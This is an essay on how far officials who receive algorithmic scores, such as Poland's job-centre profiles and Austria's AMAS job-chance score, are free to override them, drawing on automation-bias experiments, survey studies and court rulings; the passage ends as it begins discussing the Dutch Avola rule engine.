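# Algorithms that advise and humans who decide: how free is the final decision-maker?

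## What it means for an algorithm to advise and a human to decide

Many public offices, courts, hospitals and companies use software that scores people or recommends what to do about them, but leave the decision to a member of staff. In an ordinary case, an official in a benefit office opens a new claim and sees, beside the claimant's details, a score of 78 out of 100 and a recommendation to refer the claim for investigation. The official can accept the recommendation, or choose something else from a menu and type in a reason. Either way, the official signs, and the letter goes out under their name.

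A *decision-support system* is software that gives a score, a category or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Whatever it shows that person is the *advice*. The *final decision-maker* is the person whose signature or order makes the decision take effect, and an *override* is a final decision that departs from the advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains that governments keep a person in that position partly because public decisions ought to respond to individual circumstances, which rigid rules do badly.

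The benefit official has *formal freedom*, meaning that the rules permit an override. *Real freedom* is being able to override in practice, which also requires information, time, competence, authority, and no penalty for using them. An official who sees the 78 but not what produced it has little basis for challenging it, and one whose supervisor routinely reverses overrides can select that option from the menu but will rarely change the result. Similarly, under European data protection law, human involvement in a decision is meaningful only if someone really assessed the case and had the power to change the result.

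A person may be allowed to think a decision through but lack the time to do it. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, gives the example of credit applications, which an algorithm can process by the thousand every hour while a careful person needs several minutes for each. At five minutes apiece, a thousand applications would take one person more than eighty hours. A lender that wants a person to review every file has to pay for those hours or accept cursory reviews.

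Real freedom does not guarantee good decisions, either. An official with plenty of time and a tolerant boss may follow the score when it fits what he already thinks of a claimant and ignore it when it doesn't, a habit called *selective adherence*. An assessment of any such office therefore needs to establish both whether the staff could have decided otherwise and how they used any freedom they had.

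### Why a number carries authority

*Perceived objectivity* is the belief that a computed output is neutral and more reliable than a person's judgement, whether or not it is. The belief is older than computers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials came to rely on figures because of political pressure. The more common explanation is that government copied the natural sciences, where numbers had worked.

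Porter argues, roughly, that people with secure standing can justify a decision simply by saying "in my judgement". An appointed official with no electoral mandate can't, because opponents will call the judgement arbitrary, and outsiders can't easily tell a sound judgement from a prejudice. The official can instead apply a rule that would have given the same result in anyone's hands. Nobody in particular then seems to have chosen the result, and critics have to dispute the method rather than the official's judgement. On this view, numbers appeal most to officials who have the least authority of their own. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", Porter writes, in a passage that *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008) quotes when discussing the spread of quantification.

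Porter's best example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which he discusses in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before it could be authorised. The early calculations were loose, and friendly congressional committees did not examine them closely. Then project budgets grew, and so did the opposition. Electric utilities and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and waterways, sent people to the hearings to challenge the figures. The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency, fought the Corps for the right to build a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. After more than a decade of such conflicts, the solution was a uniform method applied by academic economists, which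 left both agencies less free to plan as they saw fit. Porter describes the economists' position as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that they are allowed close to the decision because everyone assumes they add nothing of their own to it.

The Kings River quarrel is worth remembering when a screen shows a 78. Both agencies had done calculations, and at least one had to be wrong about the dam's main purpose. Meyer makes the same point about present-day systems, whose output looks like mathematics even though people chose which data sources to use, how to prepare them and what the result would count for.

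Porter's argument implies that officials are protected when they follow the number, because the decision seems to come from the method. If they override it, they lose that protection, because the decision is then identifiably their own judgement. Innerarity (2024), in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, extends the argument to algorithms and argues that the appeal to objectivity protects those who decide and reassures those they decide about. He borrows from the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison the idea that machines would offer freedom from the will in place of freedom of the will.

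This history and political philosophy does more to explain why institutions adopt numbers than what a caseworker does with one. Porter's engineers produced their own figures to fend off outsiders, whereas a caseworker receives a figure from above. Whether caseworkers give more weight to advice because a computer produced it is an empirical question, and one could accept everything in Porter and still doubt that they do.

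### Procedures, reviews and blame

The other pressure on the official is *organisational subordination*, which means dependence on superiors, targets, procedures and discipline. It would operate even if the official thought the score was rubbish.

The division between advising and deciding starts with whoever writes the procedure. Meyer treats decision support as a chain of organisational choices about which decisions to use it for, how to generate the output, and what to do with the output afterwards. The official in the benefit office probably made none of these choices. Someone else decided that a score of 78 counts as high, that accepting takes one click while overriding takes a typed reason, and how many claims make up a day's work. If a supervisor then reviews every override but never samples the acceptances, staff soon learn that overriding leads to a conversation with the supervisor.

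Then there is blame. When an official follows advice that turns out wrong, the official can point to the system, the supplier and the procedure. When an official overrides advice that turns out right, there is a record with a typed reason in it. A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the official's own estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong. Let *F* be what it costs the official to follow wrong advice, and *O* what it costs to override right advice. Following then has an expected cost of *pF*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*O*. Overriding is the safer course for the official only if

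*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*).

If the organisation treats both mistakes alike, the threshold is one half, and the official does best to override whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override is penalised four times as heavily as a mistaken acceptance, the threshold rises to 0.8. An official who is 70% sure that the advice is wrong will then accept it anyway, even without any faith in computers. Conversely, an office that disciplined people for accepting obvious errors would raise *F*, the penalty for a mistaken acceptance, and so lower the threshold.

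One would have to study a given office to find out how far apart *O* and *F* are there. Porter offers a parallel from accounting. American auditors could usefully add an opinion on a company's soundness to its printed accounts, but investors could sue them if a favourable opinion proved wrong. Regulators also pressed them to report standard categories without interpretation, and the auditors largely gave way. Giving an audit opinion differs from overriding an algorithm, but the incentive is similar because in both cases the person who adds a judgement carries the risk of it.

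The auditors' position leads Porter to define an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview published by Triple Canopy, he says there is power in being allowed to deviate from the rules. If he is right, a decision-maker's real freedom will depend a good deal on rank. A senior judge and a caseworker still in a probationary period may have the same formal permission to ignore a score, but they would probably not use it equally.

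### Automation bias

People also follow automated advice when no superior is watching. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook problems the system misses, despite contrary evidence. The term comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits, but its use has since spread well beyond aviation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and treats the bias as a critical problem in healthcare, law and public administration.

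The founding experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and indicated what to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate.

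The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (about 65%). Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six of these instructions, and one followed none.

Automation bias takes two forms. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice. In the benefit office, this would mean referring an honest claimant because the system recommended it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem the system did not flag, as when a claim gets a low score and nobody opens the attachment that would have shown the problem. Omissions are harder to notice from outside because there is no bad advice on file.

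Oddly, the students did not overrate the aid. It announced 94% of events, and they put the figure at about 81% on average, so blind faith can't fully explain their errors. Skitka found that students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But there were only 39 students, and the correlations might only mean that those who had slacked off said so afterwards. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) relays the researchers' own possible explanations, which include a preference for the least mental effort, a tendency to make less effort when sharing a task, and a habit of treating the computer as an authority.

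In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same task, some alone and some in pairs. She told some of them that they must verify every directive, and for half of the crews she added the word "Verify" to each message. Neither the instruction, the added word nor a second crew member significantly reduced errors. Only an explicit lesson about automation bias helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those who didn't, but they made no fewer omissions.

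Professional pilots did no better than the students, who were earning course credit and arguably had little at stake. Aviation Today also describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect, but that pilots who reported feeling accountable checked more and erred less. The second finding came from looking back through the data, so it can't show that the feeling caused the checking. Several tasks normally compete for attention in a busy office, and a review of the wider literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds complacency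 under those conditions in experts as well as novices. It concludes that simple practice does not cure it.

The bigger difference between the simulator and the benefit office is the evidence. The students knew their gauges were perfect, so following the aid when the gauges contradicted it was plainly a mistake. An official usually has a claimant's story, some documents and a hunch, any of which may mislead. Following a score that contradicts such evidence may be sensible, and an observer who calls every such case automation bias is assuming that the official should have known better.

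It also matters whether the official looked at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form, in which people follow the system without checking contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system regardless. More time per case might help with the weak form, but it would do little for an official who has read the whole file, believes the advice is wrong, and signs anyway. Nobody can tell from the signature alone whether that official has the strong form of the bias or is just avoiding the consequences of an override.

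### Agreement, correction and influence

The *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice, is the easiest figure for organisations to produce about their own staff. Spanish police, for example, keep the computed risk level in about 95% of partner-violence cases. A rate that high proves neither that people are rubber-stamping the advice nor that the software is good.

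Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In both, the advice is right in 850 cases and wrong in 150, and officials override it 50 times. In office A, 10 of the overrides correct wrong advice and 40 replace right advice with a wrong decision. In office B, all 50 correct wrong advice.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong advice put right | 10 | 50 |
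| Right advice spoiled | 40 | 0 |
| Right decisions | 850 + 10 − 40 = 820 | 850 + 50 = 900 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Correction rate | 10 of 150, about 7% | 50 of 150, about 33% |

The two offices agree with the advice equally often. Office A would make more right decisions, 850, if it removed its officials and let the software decide. Office B gains 50 right decisions from having officials. The offices differ partly in their *correction rate*, the share of wrong advice that the final decision-maker overrides. The correction rate is also insufficient on its own, because an office that overrode all advice would have a rate of 100% and get 850 cases wrong.

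Neither figure measures influence, which is how much the advice changed people's decisions. The officials in office B might have decided all 1,000 cases the same way without the advice. Then the advice had no influence, and the 95% shows only that the officials and the software tend to reach the same conclusions. Or, working alone, the officials might have been right in 800 of the 850 cases where the advice was right and in 120 of the 150 where it was wrong, for a total of 920 right decisions. With the advice, they got 50 more right in the first group and 70 fewer in the second, for a total of 900. In that case the advice changed 120 decisions and left the office slightly worse off, but office B's record would look the same in both cases.

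A doctor can agree with an algorithm without reading its advice, because both may reach the same obvious answer. Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system, on average, in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

Measuring the influence of advice therefore requires decisions made without it, on the same or comparable cases. The flight experiment provided these, because students with and without the aid faced the same events. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students who had it made 83.03 correct responses on average, about eleven more than the 71.85 made by students without it. On the twelve events where it failed, students who had it made about six fewer correct responses, because of about two extra errors of omission and four of commission. Over all 100 events, students averaged 88.67 correct responses with the aid and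 83.68 without it.

Skitka and colleagues report in their paper's summary that students without the aid did better. That is true of the events designed to catch omissions, but over the whole session these students did worse than those with the aid. Anyone who saw only the aided group would have known how often students obeyed the aid, but not whether it had helped or harmed them.

A fuller comparison covers the person alone, the software alone, and the two together. Meyer calls it a fairly consistent finding that the two together do no better than the better one alone. Office B fits this finding in both versions imagined above. It gets 900 cases right with the software, and its officials alone would have got 900 or 920 right. Meyer also notes that few studies examine decision support in actual use. An office that introduces the software for all its staff at once has no comparison group. It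 can compare this year's decisions with last year's, but the caseload, the staff and the law may also have changed.

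## Experiments with officials: is advice followed more because a computer gives it?

The students in Skitka's flight simulator often followed a computer aid that contradicted their instruments, but the comparison group had no aid, so the experiment can't show whether a confident co-pilot giving the same wrong directions would have misled just as many. To find out, researchers have to give people identical advice and vary only whether they say it came from a computer or a person.

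### The same advice from a computer and from an expert

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested whether people follow advice more when it comes from a computer in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had. If people defer to advice because it comes from a computer, the algorithm group should have followed the prediction more often.

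Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in three experiments. The first two had 605 and 904 participants from the Dutch public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm's advice significantly more than the human expert's in any of the three.

These experiments tested for something narrower than the automation bias of the cockpit studies, though. Suppose 60% of participants follow a prediction that other evidence contradicts, both in the group told it comes from an algorithm and in the group told it comes from an expert. Most people in both groups have then gone against the other evidence. Finding no difference between the groups is therefore evidence against a special deference to computers, but people may still rely too heavily on advice from any source. In the benefit office, officials might give a score of 78 no more weight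 than a note from an experienced colleague saying "refer this one", and still give it too much.

The difference between the groups also has a margin of error, which is roughly eight percentage points either way if 605 people are split evenly between the two labels and about half of each group follow the advice. With 1,345 people, it is about five points. A large computer effect would probably have shown up, but a three-point effect could easily have been missed. In an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year, an effect of that size would change 3,000 decisions.

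The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, appeared whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

When officials follow advice selectively, a neutral score won't necessarily make their decisions neutral. Suppose two claimants both score 78, and the official refers the one with a foreign-sounding name but gives the other the benefit of the doubt. An audit of the software would find nothing wrong, because it treated both claimants identically. The official's file might not reveal the bias either, since it would show one accepted recommendation and one override, as a conscientious official's file might.

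The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

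That is plausible, but the third experiment changed the participants as well as the date. Civil servants may differ from the general public in training, or may be more careful when a survey question looks like a test of prejudice. The earlier result could also have been partly due to chance. An experiment with members of the public after the scandal, or with civil servants in a country that had no such scandal, would help separate these explanations. If the researchers are right, selective adherence can at least be reduced, though nobody knows how long the effect of a scandal lasts.

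### Police officers and advice that fits their experience

*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, looked at prior beliefs that Dutch police officers had acquired through training and work, rather than at prejudices. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each one chose which of two places to go to to help seal off the area. A mock system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the suspects' escape routes and recommended one of the places.

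In earlier interviews, officers had said that cash-machine robbers almost always flee in fast cars by motorway, so a recommendation to wait near the motorway fitted their experience and one to wait at the other place did not. The experiment randomly varied which recommendation an officer received and whether it came with a short explanation. The survey went to about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 responses.

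Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.25 when the recommendation fitted their experience and 4.87 when it didn't, a statistically significant difference. The explanations had no statistically detectable effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, and each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of doing so. But the experiment did not randomise trust, so an officer may have preferred one of the places from the start and reported trusting the advice that recommended it.

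In the study by Selten and colleagues, even advice that contradicted what officers already thought scored well above the midpoint of the scale. This suggests that the paper's conclusion, that officers trust only advice that confirms their views, is too strong.

Trusting advice more when it fits one's experience can also be perfectly good reasoning. Suppose an officer believes there is an 80% chance that the robbers will take the motorway, and that the system picks the right place 70% of the time whichever way they go. If the system recommends the motorway, the chance that it is right is

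(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%.

If it recommends the other place, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 37%.

This officer should follow the advice in the first case and override it in the second. The calculation does not justify trusting a low score more because the teacher comes from a minority, unless ethnic background is really evidence of bad teaching. The justification depends on whether the prior belief is well founded, which an agreement rate does not show.

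The robbers were fictional, so neither place was the right answer, and the experiment can't distinguish officers who rightly corrected the system from officers who were being stubborn. Selten and colleagues infer that officers may catch faulty advice that clashes with what they know, but are likely to let through errors that match their own biases. Officers may also remain unpersuaded by a system that has been carefully purged of bias, exactly where it departs from their habits.

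The survey originally included a group that received no recommendation. This group could have shown how many officers would have chosen the motorway without advice, and so how much the advice influenced the others. The researchers left it out of the analysis because it tested none of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. No officer received the same recommendation from a colleague. The experiment therefore shows how officers regard a computer's advice, but not whether the advice changed their choices or whether they would have treated a colleague's advice differently.

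Two of the three researchers have since revisited the disappointing result on explanations. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) propose a model in which an explanation's effect depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

### Objectivity and authority

People might believe that a computer is more objective without following it more often. Lee, in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, a 2018 paper, asked 228 online participants in the United States to judge decisions about workers. Each participant read one short scenario in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision. In a small pilot, people had thought that algorithms would do slightly better than managers at assigning maintenance work and scheduling café shifts, and that managers would do better at choosing job applicants and evaluating call-centre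 staff. These were the average fairness ratings, again from 1 to 7:

| Decision | Made by a manager | Made by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences in the top two rows are not statistically significant, but participants gave different reasons for their similar ratings. Those who thought a manager had assigned the maintenance work fairly tended to say that he was qualified and that giving out tasks was his job. Those who read about an algorithm said that it applied the same rules to everyone. One of them wrote, "The algorithm is merely following a set of instructions. It has no bias". These answers fit Porter's distinction between the person who can rely on position and the official who has to rely on a method.

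Lee had predicted that people would find the algorithm fairer for hiring and evaluation, because a manager has more room for favouritism in such decisions. Instead, participants found the manager much fairer. They objected that software would look for keywords, miss qualities that cannot be quantified, and fail to allow for a bad day. Those who praised its impartiality were too few to affect the averages.

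Unlike in decision support, the algorithm in the scenarios decided alone, without an official's approval. The participants were also onlookers with no decision to make. Lee showed them a definition of algorithms as sets of rules that a computer follows, and concedes that the wording may have suggested neutrality. The survey dates from 2016, and Lee expected opinions about which tasks need a human to change as the technology did. Decision support might combine the two sources of legitimacy, an official's authority and a score's apparent objectivity, but Lee did not test this.

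### Why some experiments find preference and others avoidance

Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether people like algorithmic advice. In one series of experiments, Dietvorst and his co-authors asked participants to forecast things such as airline passenger numbers, using either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, many chose their own forecasts even though the algorithm's were more accurate, a pattern called *algorithm aversion*. Logg and her co-authors found the reverse, *algorithm appreciation*, when they asked people to estimate a stranger's weight or predict how popular a song would become. Their participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people.

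Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments on how people deal with automated systems, and suggest that people's reactions depend largely on who makes the final decision. People resist handing a decision over to an algorithm, but they often welcome its advice if they keep the final say. In one experiment, participants used a forecasting algorithm more when they could adjust its output, even slightly. In another, reluctance to use medical AI disappeared once the researchers described it as supporting a doctor rather than replacing one. Chugunova and Sele describe their explanation as a hypothesis that rests on relatively few studies.

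Whether people favour an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg's team repeated the airline forecasting task, people who chose between themselves and the algorithm tended to favour themselves, apparently from overconfidence, while people who chose between the algorithm and someone else tended to favour the algorithm. Experts discount algorithmic advice more than laypeople do, and people are especially reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. This evidence suggests that a score would not easily sway a caseworker with twenty years' experience who has to decide whether a family has committed fraud.

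If Chugunova and Sele are right, people can become more willing to use an algorithm's output when they are given a small power to change it. An uncomfortable consequence is that an agency could get more compliance by offering an override button than by withholding one, even if hardly anyone pressed it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants kept the final say, so the hypothesis might lead us to expect them to prefer the algorithm, but they showed no such preference. One guess is that the task cancelled it out, because judging teachers resembles the evaluations that Lee's participants did not want algorithms to make. The review also describes an older experiment on a legal case, in which participants received correct advice from a person and incorrect advice from a computer. They very often relied on the computer, particularly when its advice was presented as explicit rules, so the form of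 the advice may have persuaded them as much as its source.

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, repeated the analysis of a laboratory experiment on honesty by Leib and colleagues and reproduced its main findings, which are consistent with the Dutch results. Advice that encouraged dishonesty raised dishonest behaviour by about 15%, while advice that encouraged honesty had no significant effect. Telling participants whether the advice came from AI or from a person made no difference. The participants were not officials, and repeating an analysis can catch errors of calculation but can't show that a new sample would behave the same way. Still, the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice looks a little like selective adherence, if we assume that some participants wanted to cheat and welcomed encouragement.

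### What a survey leaves out

In a survey, *O* and *F*, the personal penalties for a mistaken override and a mistaken acceptance, are both zero. Survey experiments are therefore a good way to test whether the word "algorithm" changes what people believe about advice, but they can't show what people do when acting on a belief may lead to a reprimand.

Chugunova and Sele describe a study in which observers blamed a doctor less for a bad decision if the doctor had followed an automated aid. In other studies, observers thought less of doctors who delegated a decision to such an aid, but not of doctors who consulted a colleague. An official deciding whether to follow an algorithm may have to weigh both effects on their reputation, depending on who is watching.

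The Dutch experiments showed participants the contrary evidence, so they tested what people do with evidence they have seen. An official with a heavy caseload may never open the attachment that contains it. Chugunova and Sele write that competing tasks, complexity and time pressure make over-reliance more likely, because people give checking the system a low priority. They cite experienced air traffic controllers, significantly fewer of whom noticed a conflict when the system had failed to flag it than when they were working manually. Professional readers of mammograms missed cancers that the software had failed to mark. These are errors of omission, which a survey is unlikely to produce when it shows the recommendation and the evidence against it on one screen.

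An experiment done in a single sitting also cannot reproduce the effects of months of use. Over time, an official may stop checking recommendations because they have almost always been sensible, or stop reading them after seeing a couple of absurd ones. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, which frontline public services mostly lack. According to Chugunova and Sele, training people to divide their attention between tasks and making them feel responsible for checking both appear to reduce over-reliance.

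The survey also did not include a superior. Selten and colleagues point to research by Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels on similar predictive policing systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch officers treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart from the recommendations as easily. Meijer and colleagues attribute this difference to the two forces' administrative culture and established routines. Officers in the two countries could therefore have had different amounts of freedom even if they held the same opinions about computers.

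## Job centres and benefit offices in Poland, Austria and the Netherlands

Welfare offices, like police forces, differ in how much freedom they give staff to ignore the software. In Poland, Austria and at least one Dutch city, the rules gave staff the final say over the software's result, but the working arrangements around that decision had little in common.

### Poland's three profiles

In May 2014 the Polish labour ministry introduced a scoring system that determined what help an unemployed person could get, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that job-centre clerks gave every unemployed person in the country a computer-based interview, and the software used the answers to place the person in one of three profiles. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that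 the interview allowed only fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers.

The profile settled which programmes a person could apply for. People in Profile I seemed ready for work and mainly needed job offers. Those in Profile II could get the widest range of help, including vocational training. The system rated people in Profile III as furthest from a job, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes them as formally excluded from most of the active programmes because they lacked "employment potential". Niklas gives the shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. Because so few people were in Profile I, the division between Profiles II and III mattered most. A laid-off worker who wanted a training course had a good chance of getting one in Profile II but a poor chance in Profile III.

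Clerks could replace the computed profile with a different one but hardly ever did. The figure usually cited is 0.58% of cases. The usual explanations are that clerks had no time to reconsider the result, feared trouble with their superiors, or believed the system was objective.

Suppose a job centre profiles 1,000 people. At the national shares, about 330 end up in Profile III, and clerks change about six profiles in total. Even if all six changes moved someone out of Profile III, they would affect fewer than 2% of the people the system had put there. A change rate of 1% would lead to much the same conclusion.

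Unemployed people could do little to get their profile corrected. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the law gave them no right to learn how the system had assigned their profile, to challenge it, or to demand that a person step in. The ministry had not published the scoring rules either. The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation, criticised the scheme as opaque and discriminatory.

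Claimants who couldn't see or contest their profiles couldn't make trouble for the clerks who accepted them, so *F*, the clerk's penalty for a mistaken acceptance, was probably close to zero. If *F* was a twentieth of *O*, the penalty for a mistaken override, a clerk had to be about 95% sure that a profile was wrong before changing it became the safer choice. Superiors would therefore not have had to punish mistaken overrides harshly for clerks to leave profiles alone.

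The 0.58% may understate the clerks' influence, however. A clerk who expected the system to misplace someone could pick a different obstacle from the list of 22 before the software calculated anything, and the statistics would then show the clerk agreeing with the computer. The scoring rules were secret, so this would have taken some guesswork, but a clerk who had seen several hundred results might have guessed quite well.

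In June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified what data job centres collected for it. The government abolished profiling in 2019. The ruling did not settle whether clerks had been free to disagree with the software. Mazur compared the algorithm with the law it was meant to apply and found discrepancies that amounted to political decisions, so a clerk who accepted the computed profile was also accepting policy choices that parliament had not made.

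### Austria's job-chance score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing its own score in 2016. It called the software the *Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (AMAS, "labour-market chances assistance system"). *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) treats it as an example of administrations using algorithms for efficiency and objectivity, at some risk to individual rights.

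*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, gives the fullest official account of the system. The software took a jobseeker's age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupational group, employment history, local labour market and time registered with the AMS. From these it estimated the probability that the person would be in work for a set number of days within a set period. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances.

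PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* summarises what each group was entitled to. The AMS concentrated on finding a job quickly for people with high chances. People with medium chances could use all its services. People with low chances could use 90–95% of its support measures, but not expensive specialist training. The Austrian low group thus lost much less than Poland's Profile III, although the loss would still matter to a jobseeker who needed that training.

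The AMS told its advisers to use the score as a starting point for a conversation. Advisers discussed the jobseeker's wishes, career and reasons for being out of work, and then judged the person's chances themselves. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement in the written support agreement.

An adviser who held a proper interview would often learn things that the score did not take into account, such as motivation, addiction, debt or housing. The score also reduced education to three levels, the highest being a high school diploma, so a recent school-leaver and an experienced engineer would presumably have scored the same on education. Some of the inputs came from jobseekers or their former employers. The AMS checked part of this information against public registers and medical reports, and acknowledged that keeping the data correct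 was a challenge with or without the algorithm.

### Five years in the Austrian courts

The AMS planned to make the score compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the processing from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that this kind of profiling needed express permission in a statute. It also relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which in principle bars decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

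The authority accepted that the AMS's guidelines left the final decision to the adviser. But the guidelines were internal, and in the authority's view they did not bind the AMS in a way that outsiders could review. It also pointed out that the AMS had shortened its appointments, which might lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines clearly made the adviser responsible. The court in effect considered only the advisers' formal freedom, because it treated whether they would routinely adopt the score as a question of how well the AMS supervised its staff, which had no bearing on whether the processing was lawful.

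The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in December 2023. It agreed that existing law gave the AMS a clear enough basis for using the data to assess people's chances. On Article 22, however, it applied the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, which the EU's Court of Justice had issued two weeks earlier. Under that ruling, a score can itself be the decision if it decisively guides what someone does next, so giving advisers the final say was not enough to avoid Article 22. The training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had made no findings about what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the judges sent the case back.

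Suppose an adviser talks to each jobseeker for half an hour, then follows the score whenever the case is unclear. If most cases are unclear, the score determines the outcome in most of them, even though the adviser has carefully considered each one. This would easily satisfy the 2020 reading of Article 22 but might not satisfy the 2023 reading. The later test is much harder to apply because it depends on the score's influence, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

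On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after examining how advisers were meant to use the system. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers always held a personal interview before they assessed anyone. Each classification came with a text explaining it, and each regional office had an "AMAS representative" whom advisers could ask to check a doubtful result. Once an adviser had corrected a value, the software could not overwrite the correction. The AMS also tracked advisers' changes so that it could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the score. The court described the advisers as "authorized or even obliged" to deviate from the computed value in individual cases.

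The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court saw no indication that AMS advisers would do so despite the guidelines and controls, but this was a prediction, because compulsory use had never begun. Skitka's flight-simulator experiments give some reason for caution, since instructing students to verify every directive made no significant difference. However, the AMS's arrangements went further than such an instruction. Advisers had to sit down with the person concerned, whereas the students had to notice a conflict while busy with something else, and the advisers' training listed what the score left out.

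The victory was of little practical use. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the decision as supporting continued use of the tool, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already had to delete all the AMAS data and that the project was "definitively dead". The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still file an extraordinary one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) repeated the legal test in June 2026 in a case about credit scoring.

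### Avola, a Dutch tool that applies the law

Caseworkers in one Dutch city use software called Avola when they decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a *rule engine*, which applies written legal rules to the facts about an applicant and makes no predictions. Legal experts check that the coded rules match the law. The city classes Avola as high risk in its algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses, but stresses there that the software makes no decisions automatically and that the caseworker has the final say.

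De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined how reliable that assurance is. They worked with four municipal employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, and two people from civil society organisations. Six of these eight drew maps of the people, institutions and procedures around Avola. De Troya and colleagues then applied a method from safety engineering that starts with a loss to prevent, here the wrongful refusal of a benefit, and traces how each safeguard against it might fail.

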